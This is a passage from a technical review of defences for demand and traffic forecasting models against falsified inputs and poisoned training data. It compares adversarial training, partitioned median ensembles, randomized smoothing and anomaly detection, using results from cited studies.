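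Testing with random noise did not reveal this weakness. Even with the worst of 100 random perturbations of the same maximum size, the ordinary weather-map model's error stayed at about 5.2%. A company that tests its forecaster only with random errors could likewise wrongly conclude that it is robust.

Adversarial training also gave some protection against attacks that steer the model toward a particular forecast. Heinrich and colleagues tried to make the models predict rising, falling, constant or zigzag output. They scored robustness from 0 to 1, combining the growth in error with how close the forecast came to the attacker's target. The ordinary weather-map model scored 0.01 or less on all four targets. The adversarially trained one scored between 0.69 and 0.79, although it had trained only on attacks that maximise error. Some individual attacks still succeeded. The score is relative to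 each model's own error on clean data, so it does not reflect the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

### When the loss of clean accuracy is worth paying

A company pays for adversarial training on every ordinary day and benefits only when someone attacks. Suppose the cost of an error is proportional to its size. If training adds a to the clean error and takes b off the attacked error, it pays off when the share of forecasts under attack exceeds

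a / (a + b)

For the weather-map model, a is 0.98 and b is 38.41, so the break-even share is about 2.5%, or one forecast in 40. For the wind-farm model, a is 0.34 and b is 0.31, so adversarial training would be worthwhile only if more than half of its forecasts were under attack.

Even one attacked forecast in 40 is a lot for a retailer. If a retailer sells 10,000 products and a dishonest supplier attacks the forecast for one of them, adversarial training is worth applying to all 10,000 only if it barely reduces accuracy on clean data. A larger reduction can be justified if the attacked forecast controls an unusually large order. It would make sense to train a separate, more robust model for those orders and keep the existing model for the rest.

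*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* cites work on solar-power forecasts that found the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In its own experiments, the financial harm from a false electricity-price forecast depended on the direction of the attacker's changes as well as their size. Squared error penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount equally, but in the ordering example from the first section, a forecast that was 10% too low did much more damage than one that was 10% too high. A retailer could use its own ordering cost as the loss, so that adversarial training searches for the changes that would cost the retailer most.

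### Training against an attacker who avoids alarms

Anand and Pappas let the attacker make any changes that do not trigger an anomaly detector. They search for these changes with gradient steps, stopping at the point where a change would trigger the detector. They then fine-tune the trained forecaster on the altered input windows, paired with the true outcomes. In their main test, the forecaster predicts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours.

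In one study, training against a detector's limits made the forecaster about 10% more robust than training with a norm budget. The study measured robustness by dividing the error under attack by the size of the attack, so lower is better. The result was 0.35 for the detector and 0.39 for the budget. The error itself was higher with the detector (225, compared with 154) because the detector let larger attacks through. The paper does not give the original forecaster's error under attack in this test, so it is unclear how much adversarial training helped.

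Their results on three other data sets do include the original forecaster. The figures are mean absolute errors.

| Data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

On the river flow and births data, the clean error fell about as much as the attacked error, or more. The forecasters may simply have benefited from extra training, as Anand and Pappas suggest when they attribute the better clean results to less overfitting. A comparison with a forecaster given the same amount of extra training on unaltered data would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report one. Only the traffic data show the usual trade-off, with clean error about 6% higher and attacked error about 5% lower.

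The PGD search also missed much stronger attacks. With a detector monitoring the size of forecast errors, the original births forecaster's error was 379.5 under PGD and 922.4 under a cruder attack that scaled the whole window up or down as far as the detector allowed. The cruder attack needs no access to the forecaster, but the attacker must know the detector's alarm threshold and have a good idea of the coming outcomes. Training against PGD therefore can't be expected to prepare a model for such an attack.

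### Choosing the changes to train against

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of input changes used in training. For instance, the adversarial training method RDAT did little against false readings shaped like a traffic jam, according to *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*.

The choice of S also determines which model training produces. The table compares two attackers. One is a rival who can place 30 fake orders, all on one day or spread over three, but cannot remove real ones. The other can move every reading by 10 in either direction.

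| Weights, latest day first | Each reading moves by up to 10 | 30 fake orders, to raise the forecast | 30 fake orders, to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.8, 0.3 | ±26 | +45 | −24 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | ±10 | +15 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ±10 | +10 | 0 |

Training with the usual limit on each reading does not favor the last forecaster over the second. Neither has a negative weight, so extra orders can never lower their forecasts. The last one is better against fake orders, because the rival cannot concentrate them on an especially influential day. A company worried mainly about fake orders should therefore train against additions with a fixed total. For a dishonest supplier, S might contain changes of up to five days to a single delivery date.

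Searches that treat each window separately add another distortion, because the model loses accuracy by learning to resist false values that differ between windows for the same reading, which nobody could enter in the stored records. The consistent attack of Su and colleagues could serve as the inner search instead. It takes about as much computation per round as PGD, but it needs all the windows that contain a reading together, and most training programs pick windows at random.

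A very broad S creates the opposite problem. A model trained to resist every gradual decline in sales, like the false one in the supermarket attack that Naveiro designed, would keep ordering products that customers no longer wanted. It might also learn to give too little weight to the first days of a successful promotion. Adding invoices or stock counts to the model's inputs can help if they would expose a false decline, and S should leave these records unchanged wherever the attacker cannot alter them.

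None of these experiments used sales, stock or freight data. The traffic results are most applicable to predicting travel times. The wind and electricity series have no promotions, stockouts or long runs of zeros, so both the protection and the loss of accuracy may differ for a retailer. A retailer would have to measure both on its own products, and check promotions separately from ordinary weeks.

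### Whether it also protects against poisoning

Adversarial training changes the inputs and trusts the outcomes. RDAT's designers limit their claims to attacks on a finished model, and Anand and Pappas assume that the training history contains no attacks. (They also credit the BackTime study with using adversarial training to develop robust models, but what that study introduced was the backdoor attack described earlier.)

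The earlier December promotion shows what happens when the outcomes are false. With two true records of 160 cartons and two false ones of 100, ordinary training led to a forecast of 130. Now suppose the company trains adversarially, and the inner search can move each forecast by c cartons through the other inputs. The worst squared error for a record with error r is

(|r| + c)² = r² + 2c|r| + c²

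With two records on each side, the best weight is still 30 and the forecast is still 130.

When the numbers of true and false records differ, the middle term pulls the forecast towards the majority, because it penalises errors in proportion to their size. With c = 10, the forecast improves from 136 to 138 if there are three true promotions and two false ones, but worsens from 124 to 122 if there are two true and three false. Adversarial training therefore makes the forecast slightly worse when a careful attacker's false records outnumber the true records of a rare event.

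A false figure in the sales history can be an input in some training examples and part of the outcome in others. Adversarial training could make the oat-milk model less sensitive to the figure in the 56 examples where it is an input, if the falsification is within the perturbation limit, but it does not correct the 28 examples where the figure is part of the outcome.

The effect of adversarial training on backdoors is harder to judge. If the trigger is smaller than the changes used in training, the search may distort it so much that the model can't learn to rely on it. But the false future remains in the data as the correct answer, so training still rewards the model for predicting it by some other means. None of the adversarial training experiments described here tested this. A company should clean its stored history before using the method, or it will train the model to predict the attacker's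 figures more reliably.

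## Model designs that limit how far a forecast can be moved

Some model designs limit how much a few training records, or a small change to the live input, can affect any forecast. They don't rely on false records fitting badly, as trimming does, or on someone choosing in advance which changes to prepare for, as adversarial training does. Some come with a certificate, meaning a proven limit on how far the forecast can move. These designs usually reduce accuracy, and for sales data the certificates are often weaker than they appear.

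### Nine forecasters and a median

In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) defend against poisoning by splitting the training data into parts that share no records, training a separate model on each part, and using the median of the models' forecasts. They call this partitioned certified regression.

Suppose nine models, each trained on a separate part of the data, forecast oat milk sales of 94, 96, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108 cartons. The median is 100. A false record belongs to only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. Even if that model then forecasts a million cartons, the median rises to at most 101, whereas the average would exceed 100,000.

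| Corrupted models | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 101 |
| 2 | 97 | 103 |
| 3 | 96 | 105 |
| 4 | 94 | 108 |
| 5 or more | No limit | No limit |

Suppose a forecast above 104 would add a case to the order. Seven of the nine models forecast 104 or less, and the median stays at or below 104 as long as five of them do. The attacker therefore has to corrupt at least three. For an odd number of models T, of which V forecast no more than the limit, the number of corrupted models that the forecast is sure to withstand is

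R = V − (T + 1)/2

which here gives 7 − 5 = 2.

A retailer doesn't know whether its nine forecasts come from clean data, but the same limit applies if attackers have already corrupted two of the models. Correcting those two would still leave the median at 104 or less.

The certificate holds for any type of model and any false records, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. None of the trimming methods described earlier offers such a guarantee for a single forecast. But the models must be completely separate, and training on the same data must always produce the same model. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not standardise their inputs with the mean and variance of the whole data set, because one false record would then have affected every model. A retailer that scales all sales by a chain-wide average would invalidate the certificate for the same reason.

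### What the split cost in experiments

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on house prices, diamond prices, temperatures and life expectancy. They counted a price forecast as correct if it was within 15% of the true price, and a temperature forecast if it was within 3°C. The last two columns show the share of forecasts that were correct and certain to stay correct after a given number of changes to the training data.

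| Data | Correct with one model | Parts | Records per part | Certified against 1 change | Certified against more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Ames | 90.4% | 25 | about 104 | 82.3% | 57.4% (8 changes) |
| House prices, Ames | 90.4% | 251 | about 10 | 63.1% | 37.1% (40 changes) |
| Diamond prices | 73.6% | 151 | about 320 | 74.6% | 38.6% (70 changes) |
| Diamond prices | 73.6% | 1,001 | about 48 | 75.2% | 24.7% (300 changes) |
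| Temperature | 85.9% | 51 | about 6,000 | 86.0% | 82.0% (20 changes) |

A change here means adding or deleting a record. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part. If the retailer assigns records by something the attacker can't alter, such as a fixed shop number, the altered record stays in the same part and counts as one change.

Splitting the data did not reduce accuracy on diamonds and temperatures, where each part had enough data for a simple linear model. On the Ames houses, which have 253 inputs, ten records per part were far too few. A neural forecaster with millions of parameters would probably lose accuracy too, unless the retailer had a very large sales history. Training need not take much longer, since each model uses only a fraction of the data, but every forecast requires running all the models.

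Two refinements give stronger guarantees from the same data. The first trains many more models and uses each record in several of them. On the Ames houses, this raised the share certified against eight changes from 57.4% to 69.6%, using 425 models instead of 25, each still trained on a 25th of the data. Computing the exact guarantee also becomes a hard search problem. The solver often needed only a few seconds, but its time limit was 20 minutes, which is too long for a shop with thousands of products.

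The other refinement checks how many records an attacker must change to corrupt each model, whereas the basic method assumes that one is enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd retrained each model repeatedly, leaving out a different record each time, to see whether its forecast stayed within the limit. This test covers only deletions, so it does not cover an insider who overwrites true sales figures. It is still useful against an attacker who only adds records, because deleting the false ones restores the clean data. With both refinements, about half of the forecasts on the Ames and life-expectancy data were certified against changes to 1% of the training records.

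Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried a design with no trained models. It forecasts the median outcome of the half or so of the training records most similar to the case being forecast. It was correct only 54% of the time on the Ames houses and 16% on diamonds. However, 40% of its Ames forecasts were certified against 80 changes, compared with 0.2% for the basic method with 251 parts. Its forecasts are so stable because it hardly distinguishes one house from another.

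### One false figure in many windows

The certificate's guarantee is measured in training examples, and for a forecaster each example is a window. With 12 input and 12 output steps, one reading appears in up to 24 windows. If the retailer assigns windows to nine models at random, one false reading enters the training data of 8.5 models on average. Corrupting five is enough to control the median, so the nine models offer no guarantee against one false reading.

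More models would help, but the number needed rises quickly. The retailer needs at least 49 models to be sure of withstanding one false reading that appears in 24 windows. In the oat-milk forecaster described earlier, one figure appears in 84 windows, so the minimum is 169 models. Two years of sales give only 647 windows, fewer than four per model.

A large catalogue gives each model more data. Ten thousand products with the same history provide about 6.5 million windows, or some 38,000 for each of the 169 models. But two days of false data, if far enough apart, could still affect 168 of those models. To withstand 20 such days, the retailer would need at least 3,361 models and would have to run all of them for every forecast.

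### Splitting by period, shop or supplier

The retailer can avoid this by keeping all the windows that contain a given reading in the same part. One way is to cut the history into periods and discard every window that crosses a boundary.

Training a separate model on each week of readings suits travel-time data. A week has 2,016 five-minute readings, which contain 1,993 complete 24-step windows, so splitting the data by week loses about 1% of the windows. A hacker who controls a carrier's feed for ten days can affect at most three of the weekly models.

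It works much less well for daily sales. Two years split into nine equal periods gives 81 days per period, but the oat-milk model needs 84 days for a single training example. Five periods of 146 days give 63 examples each, or 315 in total, so the split loses about half of the training examples. If the history starts in January, only two of the five models are trained on December sales, and the other three can outvote them on Christmas sales.

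Splitting the training data by shop lets each model train on every season. A chain with 45 shops could train nine models on five shops each, and a dishonest employee in one shop could then corrupt only one model. The other eight would forecast that shop's sales without having trained on its history, though they would still take its recent sales as input. The loss of accuracy may be modest, because retailers that fit one global model to all their series already rely on shops and products resembling one another.

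This protection disappears when all the shops share the false record. If a supplier misreports a promotion to head office, the false plan enters the training data of all nine models. Splitting the data by supplier would confine it to one model, but the models would then capture less of how one brand's promotion affects another brand's sales.

| Split | How far one false sales figure can spread | Attacker it works against | What each model misses |
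|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Up to 84 oat-milk models | Someone with very few false figures | Little in particular |
| Periods | One model | An intruder with brief access | Other seasons and years |
| Shops | One model, if windows do not mix shops | Staff or fake orders in a few shops | Other shops' histories |
| Suppliers | One model, if windows do not mix suppliers | One dishonest supplier | Rival brands |

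None of these splits protects against every attacker. The backdoor attack BackTime scatters false figures over the whole history, so it could corrupt every period. An insider with access to the central database could alter every part of any split. Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned records to parts only at random, so their results do not show how much the other splits would reduce accuracy. A retailer can measure this by training the models on its own sales data and comparing the accuracy of their median forecast with that of its current forecast.

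The retailer should check promotions separately, because taking a median can remove the effect of rare events. In the earlier December example, only two of the 1,000 weekly records came from the promotion. If the retailer divides the records among nine models, at most two of them are trained on promotion records, and the median forecast for next December is 100 cartons instead of 160. Even without an attack, this forecast is worse than the 130 cartons that a single model predicted after poisoning. The certificate limits how far false records can move a forecast, but it doesn't guarantee that the original forecast was accurate. The retailer could estimate the promotion's effect separately, from records that it has checked against invoices, and add it to the median.

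### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Splitting the training data is no help against evasion. If someone falsifies yesterday's sales, all nine models read the same false figure.

Randomized smoothing limits how strongly a trained forecaster can react to such a change. It works as follows:

1. Add random noise to every reading in the window, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
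2. Make a forecast from the noisy window.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise, and average the forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 cartons if yesterday's sales were 105 or less, and 200 if they were higher. If sales were 104, an attacker can double the forecast by adding two false sales. Averaging the forecast over many copies of the sales figure, each with random noise added (σ = 20), reduces this effect. The noisy figure exceeds 105 in 48% of the copies before the attack and 52% after it, so the averaged forecast rises by only 4 cartons, from 148 to 152, instead of by 100. However, the averaged forecast also barely distinguishes between true sales of 104 and 106, which makes it less accurate if the original forecaster was right to treat them differently.

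Smoothing does not protect a linear forecaster, because the noise averages out. The forecaster with weights 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3 from the previous section gives the same average forecast with or without noise, and an attacker who can change each reading by 10 can still shift it by 26. Smoothing helps with neural networks and decision trees, whose forecasts can change abruptly when a reading changes slightly.

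### How the bound works, and how loose it is

If the forecast always lies between 0 and some maximum B, smoothing provides a certificate, which is a guaranteed limit on how far a perturbation of a given size can move the smoothed forecast. Let d be the Euclidean size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as in the ordering example from the first section.

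Write the smoothed forecast as a fraction p of B. The certificate rests on a result that Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, take from earlier work on classifiers: if p is the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 over normal noise, the attack can change Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ. The attacked fraction is therefore at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ)

The increase over p is the area under the normal curve on an interval of length d/σ. The area is largest when the interval is centred on zero, where the curve is highest. It then runs from −d/2σ to d/2σ and covers an area of 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. The same argument applies to a decrease, so no perturbation of size d can move the smoothed forecast by more than

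B × (2Φ(d/2σ) − 1)

No general bound can be tighter, because the forecaster that jumps from 100 to 200 reaches this one. Its forecasts span a range of 100, so with a perturbation of 2 and σ of 20, the bound is 4.0, which equals the actual shift.

For most forecasters the bound is much too cautious. With B = 1,000 and d/σ = 0.5, it is about 197 cartons. A retailer can get a slightly tighter bound by using the actual forecast. If the smoothed forecast is 100, the first formula guarantees that it stays below 217, and the corresponding lower bound guarantees that it stays above 37. Capping each forecast at 300 before averaging narrows the range to 53–158. That range is still wide for someone placing an order, and the cap would cut off any genuine demand above 300.

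The Euclidean measure is also poorly suited to business records. With σ = 20, the ratio of 0.5 covers an attacker who changes one day's sales by 10 cartons, or all 56 days by about 1.3 each. Entering 400 cartons instead of 100 for a single day is a perturbation of size 300, and the bound then practically equals B, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing the bound back to 197 would take noise with a standard deviation of 600 on sales of about 100 a day, which would obscure the real sales pattern. An anomaly detector is a better defense against such a conspicuous false figure.

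The certificate also applies to the exact average, but real systems average over a limited number of copies. For forecasts between 0 and 1,000 cartons, the standard error with 100 copies can be as high as 50 cartons. The retailer has to add a margin for this error or run more copies.

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that their median argument also applies to evasion defences based on voting. Such a defence could help against an attacker who makes large changes to a few readings. Suppose a retailer makes nine forecasts of tomorrow's sales, each using a different set of days, taken at nine-day intervals from the last 56. One day's false sales figure then affects only one forecast, however large the falsification, and the table at the start of this section applies. But a real jump in demand also reaches only one more forecast each day. For the first four days, most of the nine forecasts use no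 data from after the jump, so the median can hardly respond.

### Smoothing compared with noisy training

Yoon and colleagues did early work on smoothing for forecasters that predict a range of outcomes. Their main theorem limits how fast the predicted distribution can shift as a perturbation shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't by itself give a guarantee for a perturbation of a stated size. The bound derived above gives that guarantee for an average forecast.

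They tested smoothing on DeepAR, a neural forecaster that feeds its own predictions back in to forecast further ahead. They also tried training DeepAR on data with 10% random noise added to every reading, which takes far less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't search for harmful changes. The table shows the error of the forecast for the next time step, as a percentage of the actual values. The attacker could change one reading by 40% or spread the change over many readings, which comes to about 4% each for a window of 96 hourly readings. Each pair of numbers gives the clean error first, then the error under attack.

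| Data | Ordinary | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.8 / 10.8 | 1.5 / 9.0 | 1.3 / 4.5 | 1.4 / 4.3 |
| M4-Daily (mixed daily series) | 1.8 / 16.7 | 2.6 / 14.5 | 2.7 / 7.0 | 2.8 / 7.2 |
| Road traffic | 14.6 / 34.2 | 19.6 / 32.1 | 14.9 / 26.5 | 18.6 / 27.8 |
| Electricity use | 7.1 / 32.0 | 6.6 / 32.0 | 6.9 / 16.5 | 6.5 / 16.1 |

Training with noise provided most of the protection. It roughly halved the forecast error under attack on three of the four data sets, while smoothing alone reduced it by at most a sixth. On the electricity data, smoothing did not reduce the error at all, perhaps because the researchers smoothed those readings with only 10% noise, compared with 50% for the other data sets.

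Smoothing did better against larger attacks. When the attacker could change one traffic reading by 100%, or many by less, smoothing reduced the error from 56.1% to 48.9%, while training with noise barely helped. But smoothing also raised the clean error on traffic by a third. By the break-even rule from the previous section, it does more good than harm there only if attackers target more than about 70% of forecasts at the smaller attack size, or 41% at the larger one. Training with noise did much less harm to clean forecasts. Averaged over all predicted time steps, it even made them slightly more accurate on the three data sets for which Yoon and colleagues report this.

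A second experiment added one false reading at the end of the window and measured how far the later forecasts moved. This resembles a rival placing a burst of fake orders the night before the retailer forecasts. On M4-Daily, a false reading twice the true value moved the ordinary model's forecasts by 27%. A version of smoothing that adds noise only to the newest readings and the model's own predictions reduced this to 19%, and training with noise reduced it to 10%. The measure compares the new forecasts with the old ones, not with actual outcomes, so a model that failed to respond to a real doubling of demand would also score well.

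For the attacks in the table, Yoon and colleagues scaled the noise to each reading, which works poorly for slow-selling products. On a day with no sales, 50% noise is still zero, so smoothing changes nothing. The attack budget divides each change by the true reading, so it also rules out any fake sale on such a day, although a rival could easily place one. A retailer would need noise in whole units for these products.

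### A simulated attacker that learns during training

Liu and colleagues, who had shown that an attacker can distort one series by altering others, extended the smoothing certificate to forecasters that handle many series together. For perturbations of any size, their theorem limits the change in the predicted probability that all the series stay below chosen levels. The limit is √m × d/σ, where m is the number of series. For ten series and d/σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.58, which guarantees nothing because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The factor √m seems unnecessary. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the result used above applies to it directly and, at the same d/σ, limits the change to 0.197 for any number of series.

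Their other defence is a form of adversarial training. Its main component, the "sparse layer", is separate from the forecaster and simulates an attacker who alters only a few series. The layer selects series to alter at random and draws the size of each change from a normal distribution. It learns both the selection probabilities and the distribution. A formula keeps the expected number of altered series at or below a limit κ. With ten equally attractive targets and κ = 3, the layer alters each one 30% of the time.

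Training in Liu and colleagues' mini-max defence alternates between updating the sparse layer to increase the forecaster's expected squared error and updating the forecaster to predict the true outcomes from the altered windows. The finished forecaster runs without the sparse layer. The defender has to guess κ and doesn't know which series a real attacker will target.

The table shows the results for ten series from each of two data sets, under an attack that also used a sparse layer. The figures are weighted quantile losses, which score the predicted range of outcomes. Lower is better. The smoothed model was also trained with noise.

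| Data and altered series | No defence | Trained with noise | Smoothed | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, none | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, up to 1 | 0.243 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| Traffic, up to 9 | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.191 |
| Electricity, none | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity, up to 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, up to 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
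| Electricity, up to 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

On the traffic data, the mini-max model's loss hardly rose even when the attacker could alter nearly every series. Smoothing added little to training with noise, as Yoon and colleagues also found.

On the electricity data, all three defences did worse than no defence when the attacker altered a single series, the case closest to a supplier who can falsify the records of only one product. The mini-max model also did worse than the undefended model when three series were altered. The mini-max model's loss fell from 0.808 to 0.527 when the attacker could alter five series instead of three, although an attacker with more options should do at least as much damage. The attack therefore probably missed some of the worst changes, or the results vary a lot between runs. Small differences in the table are thus weak evidence that one model is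 better than another, and a retailer should repeat such a test several times before relying on it.

### Pretrained forecasters

A retailer that uses a pretrained forecaster can't split the original training data or retrain the model from scratch with a sparse layer. But it can choose between models, and some designs may be harder to manipulate.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six pretrained models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. Their data included sales, which few studies of attacks on forecasters use, as well as energy, weather, transport, web and health data. The attacker could change only a set share of the readings in the input window, each by a limited amount. By default these were the most recent readings, where the researchers found the models most vulnerable. In some attacks the attacker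 had full knowledge of the model, and in others could only send it inputs and observe its forecasts.

Small changes steered the forecasts of all six models in ways the attacker chose, such as reversing a trend, adding a gradual drift or raising the whole forecast. The attacker did not need to know future sales, because the attack used the model's own unaltered forecast as its reference. If a company sells forecasts through an online service, an attacker might therefore be able to rehearse on the same model that a retailer uses. The attacker would still have to know or guess the retailer's recent sales figures and find a way to falsify them.

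Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may be more robust if it is structurally sparse, which usually means that only part of the network processes any given input, or if it was pretrained on several kinds of task instead of forecasting alone. These suggestions are tentative because the six models also differ in size, training data and the way they represent numbers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one feature. Testing a feature's effect would require two models that differ only in that feature.

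Smoothing can be applied to any of the six, since it needs only repeated forecasts. With 100 noisy copies per window, a retailer with 10,000 products would run the model a million times for each round of forecasts. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that smoothing a model that never trained on noisy data would help only a little. Fine-tuning the model on the retailer's own sales with added noise might help more, but it would also let anyone who can falsify those sales poison the model.

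## Detecting altered inputs while the model is running

An anomaly detector checks each input window before anyone acts on the forecast. Many detectors leave the forecaster unchanged, so a company can add one even to a pretrained model that it can't retrain. It is hard to catch a handful of false readings without raising hundreds of alarms about true ones.

### Three checks on a suspicious figure

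Suppose a shop sells about 100 cartons of oat milk a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and the database shows 400 for Monday.

The simplest check compares each sales figure with the product's own history. Sales of 400 are 20 standard deviations above average, so almost any rule would flag them. But a false figure of 120 would pass, and so might false figures that fall by two cartons a day, because the recent average falls with them. Anand and Pappas showed that an attacker without access to the forecaster can also stay below the threshold of an alarm based on the size of forecast errors. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, stronger attacks on an electricity-price forecaster did more damage but were easier to see in plots of the inputs. The researchers judged from these plots that 0.1 was the highest attack rate that could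 go unnoticed, which is weak evidence of what an automatic check would catch.

A company can also compare the figure with related records. If the shop took card and cash payments for only 100 cartons, the figure of 400 is wrong, even if it looks plausible. Sales of other plant milks, or of oat milk in nearby shops, give weaker evidence. This check fails when the attacker can alter the related records too, as happened when navigation interference near Hormuz altered the reported positions of whole groups of ships.

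The remaining check compares forecasts made from different versions of the input window, for instance with some days left out, and raises an alarm if they disagree. False values tuned to work together should lose their effect when some are missing. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that detectors of this kind, borrowed from classifiers, were barely better than guessing at spotting backdoor triggers.

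### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a retailer forecasts 10,000 series, an attacker has falsified five of them, and a detector catches 90% of falsified series while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 4.5 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones, so only about 4% of alarms are real. The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
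|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |

Five falsified series a day is also a lot. If the attack happens on only one day a year, staff will see about 36,500 false alarms and 4.5 true ones that year.

This problem doesn't show in published scores because researchers often test on equal numbers of clean and attacked windows. On such a test set, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, would be 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for a detector that flagged every window.

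Raising an alarm only when two checks flag the same series helps if their errors are independent. In that case, two checks with the rates above would catch 81% of falsified series and wrongly flag 0.01% of the others, so about 80% of alarms would be real. But real events can trigger both checks. If 50 products are on promotion and both checks flag all of them, the share of real alarms falls to about 7%.

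Altered inputs are still difficult to detect when inputs are tested in batches. *USAD* (2026) looks for altered inputs to classifiers by comparing a batch with clean reference data, but it needs much larger batches when only a very small share of the inputs is altered.

### Comparing each sensor with its neighbours

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, by Qingzhao Zhang, contains the most thorough test of a check on related series. The test used the false-congestion attack described earlier, which makes readings on a short stretch of road look like a jam. The attacker had full access to the forecaster and its defences, altered the readings of five connected sensors and their immediate neighbours, and searched for the most harmful values over 40 rounds.

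Zhang's defence, VetTraffic, calculates how far each reading differs from the readings upstream and downstream, and how abruptly it has changed. If a sensor reports 40 mph while the upstream average is 65 and the downstream average 63, the differences are −25 and −23. A neural network that also passes information between neighbouring sensors turns these measurements into a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A small additional network, the adapter, then changes what the forecaster sees:

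adjusted input = reading + adapter(reading, suspicion, neighbours' average, upstream and downstream differences)

VetTraffic gives a suspicious reading less weight without deleting it. Replacing the reading with the average of its neighbours would discard information, and would fail if the attacker had also altered the neighbours.

VetTraffic builds on a forecaster already adversarially trained on the false-congestion attack and keeps that forecaster's parameters fixed. The adapter initially outputs zero, so the system's forecasts start out identical to the forecaster's. Training then adjusts the detector and adapter to reduce forecast error on clean and attacked inputs, with a penalty for missing altered sensors or flagging unaltered ones. Zhang kept the version with the lowest forecast error on attacked validation data, leaving the adapter's output at zero if the adapter didn't reduce that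 error.

### What detection added in 15 tests

Zhang tested five forecasters on three data sets. PEMS-BAY and METR-LA record speeds in miles per hour in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and PeMS-D4 records vehicles per five minutes. The table shows the mean absolute error on the targeted stretch of road. "Norm-bounded training" is RDAT, an adversarial training method that prepares a model for changes within a fixed limit per reading.

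| Forecaster | Data | No defence | Norm-bounded training | Training on this attack | Detection added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet | METR-LA | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Graph WaveNet | PeMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| STGCN | PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| STGCN | METR-LA | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| STGCN | PeMS-D4 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
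| DCRNN | PEMS-BAY | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| DCRNN | METR-LA | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| DCRNN | PeMS-D4 | 102.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| STTN | PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STTN | METR-LA | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STTN | PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| STAGGCN | PEMS-BAY | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| STAGGCN | METR-LA | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| STAGGCN | PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

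Detection reduced the error further in 13 of the 15 cases, with a median improvement of about 12%, but most of the protection came from training on the same attack. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, that training cut the error from 41.1 to 14.3 mph, and detection cut it by another 2.4 mph, to 11.9 mph. That is still six times the undefended model's error on clean data.

Both exceptions occurred on the noisy Los Angeles data, where detection made no difference to STGCN and made STTN slightly worse. Zhang repeated the runs with different random seeds for only three of the 15 cases. The gains held in those three, but gains as small as 0.3 or 0.4 in the other cases may be due to chance.

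Norm-bounded training left five of the models with a larger error than no defence. But it halved STTN's error on PEMS-BAY, and on PeMS-D4 it gave STTN the lowest error of any defence, 13.6 compared with 17.2 for detection. A company would need to try it on its own forecaster before ruling it out against this attack.

Detection also helped in 13 of 15 cases when Zhang let the attacker alter sensors further from the target than in training. Zhang concludes that the advantage of detection grows as the attack departs from the one used in training. This held for Graph WaveNet, but for STGCN on PEMS-BAY the advantage rose from 1.1 to 3.3 mph and then fell to 2.0 as the attack spread. STGCN's error with detection rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph over the same range, so the defence had lost most of its value.

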